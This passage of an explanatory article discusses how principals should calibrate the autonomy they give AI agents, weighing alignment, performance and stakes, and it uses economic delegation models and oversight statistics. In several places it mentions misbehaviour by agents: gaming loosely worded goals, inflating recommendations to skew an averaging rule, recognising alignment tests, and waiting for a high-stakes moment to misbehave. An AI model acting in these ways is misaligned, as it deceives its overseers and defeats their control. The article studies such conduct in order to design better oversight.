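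An agent can behave this way without having developed aims of its own. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a gap between what the principal writes and what she means. For example, an agent told to "resolve tickets quickly" may close them unresolved. A more capable agent could find more ways to satisfy the wording without doing what she meant, so this gap too might widen as systems improve.

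### Adjusting authority as evidence arrives

If the principal is unsure how far the agent's goals differ from its own and how accurate the agent is, it can start by delegating little and adjust later. In *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, Dixon (2026) proposes that an organisation act on a weighted average of the AI's recommendation and one from an established process it has validated. The AI's weight ranges from 0, where the organisation ignores the AI, to 1, where it follows the AI completely. The organisation updates the weight as it gets evidence about the AI's reliability. It relies mainly on checked results, because the AI's own statement of confidence may be a poor guide to its accuracy.

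In the standard example, suppose the established process always recommends 1/2 and the AI has no bias but makes random errors. If its errors are typically about 0.3, the best weight to give the AI is 0.48. If later evidence shows that they are only about 0.1, the weight should rise to 0.89.

In simulations, Dixon compared the adaptive rule with five simpler ones. The adaptive rule scored best when the AI was fragile, improving or good. When the AI was persistently poor, a simpler rule that moved quickly back towards the established process did better.

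Averaging works less well when the agent wants a different outcome and knows the rule. If its recommendation counts for half, it can exaggerate until the average is what it wants, just as an agent can offset a promised discount. Averaging can set how many shares a fund buys, but many decisions, such as whether to delete a database, are yes-or-no choices that can't be averaged.

Herrmann and colleagues sketch a related approach in which the principal tries both delegating and deciding alone, and gradually favours whichever has worked better. In their preliminary simulations, this usually led to the right choice. They point out that trial and error becomes less suitable as the stakes rise, because the principal suffers the consequences of the errors.

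### Alignment, performance or stakes

In the delegation models, the best cap depends on the agent's bias, which supports basing autonomy on measured alignment. A second application by Bergemann and colleagues indicates when better measurement would help most. Suppose the principal thinks a system's bias is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2. Under the best cap she loses 0.0154, compared with 0.0087 if she knew the bias was exactly 0.1. If the two possibilities are instead 0.2 and 0.4, a known bias of 0.3 would lower her loss only from 0.055 to 0.054. Reducing doubt about a system's aims therefore helps most when the system is already fairly well aligned, because a badly aligned one needs a tight cap anyway.

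However, nobody has a measurement like this. Tests of alignment can mislead if the system recognises them, and METR's finding suggests that results from easy tasks may not hold for hard ones.

Performance is much easier to observe. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic's own staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. For ordinary work, this is a sensible reason to relax control, as an employer would with a person. But if an agent has a reason to wait for a high-stakes chance to misbehave, a good record on low-stakes tasks is weak evidence that it can be trusted. The record also includes only the failures that somebody noticed.

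More autonomy does not reliably improve results. In *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026) measured agents' autonomy in a simulated beer supply chain and found that it was only weakly linked to costs. Firms further from the customer did better with more autonomous agents, while those nearer the customer did worse. A firm would therefore need to know how an agent performs at the firm's position in the chain, not just the agent's overall score.

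One advantage of basing autonomy on the stakes is that the principal can often judge them without knowing anything about the agent's mind. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface in early 2026 appeared irreversible. If people reviewed only those, they would have far fewer requests and might read them properly. However, Claude itself classified the actions, and a long series of reversible steps can still add up to serious damage. Feng and colleagues also warn that an agent told to seek approval for consequential actions may not reliably recognise them.

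In the standard example, higher stakes alone are not a reason to take a decision away from the agent. If every loss is ten times as large, the principal loses 0.1 by delegating to an agent with a bias of 0.1, but 0.83 by deciding in ignorance. Higher stakes can, however, give her a reason to find out the truth herself. Suppose the time and effort of investigating are equivalent to a loss of 0.05. At the original stakes she does better to delegate, which loses her only 0.01, but at ten times the stakes she does better to investigate and then decide.

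Actual oversight doesn't obviously follow this pattern. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. The most complex tasks are not always the most important, and approving each step of a long task is impractical. But complex tasks also take the most effort to investigate, so a person may leave an important decision to the agent just because checking it would take too long.

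The three criteria suit different decisions. For frequent, reversible work, a record of performance is probably enough, because mistakes get noticed and do little harm. Stakes are the better guide to where a person should focus her limited attention. Evidence about alignment matters most for rare, important decisions that she can't check herself, because she has no record to rely on and can't redo the decision if the agent's goals differ from hers.
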